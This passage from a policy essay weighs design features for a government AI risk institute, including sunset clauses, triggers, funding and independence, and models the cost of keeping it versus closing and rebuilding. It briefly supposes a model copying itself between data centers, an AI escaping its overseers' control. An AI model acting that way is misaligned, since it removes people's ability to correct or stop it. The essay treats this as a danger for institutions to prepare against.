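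The best reply to these critics is that regulation may come even without an institution. Watney expects AI laws to come in sudden bursts after a shock, as the PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security did after September 11, 2001. If nobody has prepared good proposals by then, legislators will use whatever is available, including rules written by the industry. The disagreement is about whether rules made early without much evidence are worse than rules made quickly in a panic. The critics may well be right about detailed licensing rules. But a small institute that cannot block products has fewer ways to do harm, and it could improve rules made in a panic.

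### Design features and their side effects

An institution's founders can choose how it deals with a long wait. Each of the usual design features protects against one kind of decline, but most make another kind more likely.

| Feature | Guards against | Makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ossification, and the survival of a captured body | Termination, sometimes by accident |
| Scheduled review | Ossification | Capture, if industry supplies most of the evidence |
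| Rule that starts when a model shows a measured ability | Termination, by sparing companies needless costs during the wait | Ossification, if the measure goes out of date |
| Definition set by a regulator | Ossification | Capture |
| Multi-year funding | Termination | Ossification |
| Independence from ministers | Conversion to a new government's goals | Capture, because fewer politicians are watching |
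| Everyday tasks that use the same skills | Termination and loss of skill | Mission drift |

Sunset clauses usually end fewer agencies and powers than their supporters hope. In the 1970s and early 1980s, about three dozen American states adopted laws that required agencies to justify their existence or close, and roughly a third later repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time and rarely led to the closure of an important agency. The PATRIOT Act set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020.

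When a sunset clause does end a program, the reason may have little to do with the program's merits. The US Department of Homeland Security had a program that required chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the program's legal authority expired. An AI institute would be vulnerable in the same way, since senators have little reason to make time for it in a quiet year.

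The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of twenty-five years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to get a commitment to finish negotiating a test-ban treaty by 1996. The deadline forced governments to renegotiate while they still wanted the treaty. A legislature could get some of this benefit by requiring a vote on an AI risk institute every seven years. If the institute continued by default when no vote took place, it would not close by accident.

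Scheduled reviews need someone who can enforce them. The US health department skipped three yearly reviews of its medical stockpile before COVID-19. The Environmental Protection Agency has also often missed its legal deadline to review air quality standards every five years, but citizens can sue it when it does. After the American Lung Association won such a case in 1994, the agency finished an overdue review and in 1997 set the first national limits on fine particles. If outsiders could sue over a missed review of an AI threshold, officials would find it harder to skip one, although AI companies could use the same right to press for weaker rules.

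Winter and Bullock also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. Stock exchanges have had a similar rule since 1988, when they agreed to halt trading automatically after a large fall. The rule was first triggered nine years later, so a trigger can still work after years without use. But its thresholds were a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index. The first threshold was 250 points in 1988, about 12% of the index. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350, but share prices had risen so much that this was less than 5%. As a result, the rule halted trading during a much milder fall than its designers had feared. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year, and a later version of the rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

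AI abilities are harder to measure than share prices. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people make dangerous weapons, though it had not confirmed this. A legal trigger would need a rule for such cases. It would also need people to keep the tests up to date, so it can postpone the cost of strict regulation but can't replace a testing institute.

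Winter and Bullock cite California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of a definition that should have been easier to change. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. But changing the cost limit alone would not have brought that model under the bill, which also had a computing limit of 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's base model took only about 3 × 10^24, so a regulator would have had to change both limits. A regulator should also have to publish the evidence for each change, since export control officials raised their limit based on unchecked industry claims.

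Multi-year funding protects an institution only as long as politicians don't redirect the money. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines to defend against terrorism, because manufacturers wanted assurance that they would have a buyer. Congress later took some of the money for other purposes, and it returned to yearly funding when the ten years ended. Finland's levy for emergency supplies has lasted longer, perhaps because it doesn't depend on a large sum that politicians can divert to other programs. Under either arrangement, guaranteed money may leave an institution with less reason to replace old methods.

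In Lewis's data, American agencies that were legally independent of the president tended to last longer, but a recent ruling makes that a less reliable guide. In June 2026, as a reader of Bullock's essay pointed out, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An AI commission with fixed terms and seats for both parties might therefore have little protection from a president who wanted to change its goals. Watney's alternative is to win enough support in both parties that a new government would rather revise an institution than close it. Such support is harder to write into a statute, but it doesn't depend on the courts.

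As FEMA's history shows, everyday tasks can push an institution's original job aside. Staff also practice only the skills those tasks require, and other skills can fade quickly. Many people who learn to resuscitate a heart attack victim, for example, lose much of the skill within a year without further training. An AI institute might therefore need to rehearse, at least once a year, decisions its daily work never requires, such as whom to call if a model is copying itself between data centers.

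### Keep the institute, or close it and rebuild

A finance ministry could reasonably ask why it should pay for these features rather than close the institute and build a new one when signs of danger appear. The answer depends mainly on whether those signs would leave enough time to rebuild.

Suppose an institute costs $84 million a year, the figure Watney gives for the American center, and that the danger it guards against arrives in thirty years. Keeping it open until then would cost $2.52 billion. If the government closes it instead, it saves $84 million a year until the signs appear, W years before the danger. It then rebuilds over R years at twice the normal yearly cost, because it has to hire people quickly. The net saving from closing is

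$84 million × (30 − W − R)

If the warning is shorter than the time needed to rebuild, the country has no working institute for the first R − W years of the danger. Suppose a working institute would prevent $10 billion of harm in each of those years. With a rebuilding time of four years, the results are:

| Warning before the danger | Net saving from closing | Years of danger without an institute | Extra harm | Better choice |
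|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2.10 billion | 3 | $30 billion | Keep |
| 2 years | $2.02 billion | 2 | $20 billion | Keep |
| 3 years | $1.93 billion | 1 | $10 billion | Keep |
| 4 years | $1.85 billion | 0 | none | Close and rebuild |
| 5 years | $1.76 billion | 0 | none | Close and rebuild |

The saving hardly changes from row to row, but the harm falls from $30 billion to nothing. Closing would become the better choice once the warning was as long as the time needed to rebuild, whether that was three years or five. In the last two rows, closing would still be better even if the catastrophe were far larger, because the new institute would be ready in time. People who argue for keeping the institute because the stakes are enormous therefore also have to argue that the warning would be short.

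The choice also depends on how likely the danger is to arrive at all. If the chance is only 10%, closing the institute saves about $2.5 billion in expectation but, with one year of warning, adds $3 billion in expected harm, so keeping it is slightly better. With two years of warning, the expected extra harm is $2 billion and closing is better. If the institute would prevent $100 billion of harm a year instead, keeping it is better for any warning of three years or less. Discounting future costs at 3% a year would reduce harm thirty years away to about 41% of its value, which would favor closing but would not change any row of the table.

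How long rebuilding would take is uncertain, and past cases suggest it could be slow or fast. Around 2000, the United States began planning to refurbish the warheads on its submarine missiles and needed a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. Congress's auditors later found that few records of the process existed and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Production did not resume until 2008. Britain, by contrast, announced its AI taskforce in April 2023 and published its first test results about thirteen months later. It could hire people whom companies and universities had already trained to test models. A government that wanted only a testing team might build one in a year or two, while one that also needed new legal powers and secure laboratories could easily take five.

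The length of the warning is even less certain. Watney notes that the main institutions for controlling nuclear weapons took about twenty-five years to develop, and that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of recursive self-improvement starting within one to two years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, governments would have plenty of time to prepare for AI's effects on jobs, but less for attackers, who might use a dangerous ability within weeks of its release.

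A government also loses some of the warning time while it decides whether to act. If signs appear three years ahead and ministers spend eighteen months arguing over whether they are real, only eighteen months remain to rebuild the institute. A government that has closed its institute will probably argue for longer, since it will have fewer people who can judge the evidence. Closing the institute could therefore reduce the time available to rebuild it.

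A small permanent core might be better than either full operation or complete closure. Suppose a government could spend $20 million a year on a team that watched for signs, maintained the tests and could rebuild the full institute in two years instead of four. With two years of warning, this would leave no gap and save about $1.6 billion compared with full operation. It would cost only about $400 million more than complete closure, and closure would allow $20 billion of extra harm in the same case. With one year of warning, even the core would leave a one-year gap.

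Watney suggests that organizations like METR could also build some of this capacity outside government, and that the government could take it over when needed. Donors may be more patient than legislators, but such organizations would have no legal right to see a company's models and might lose their funding when donors' interests changed. A core inside the government is easy to cut a little more each year. FEMA was left with 4.5 positions for wartime mobilization, and a core that small could keep records but could hardly rebuild an institute in two years.
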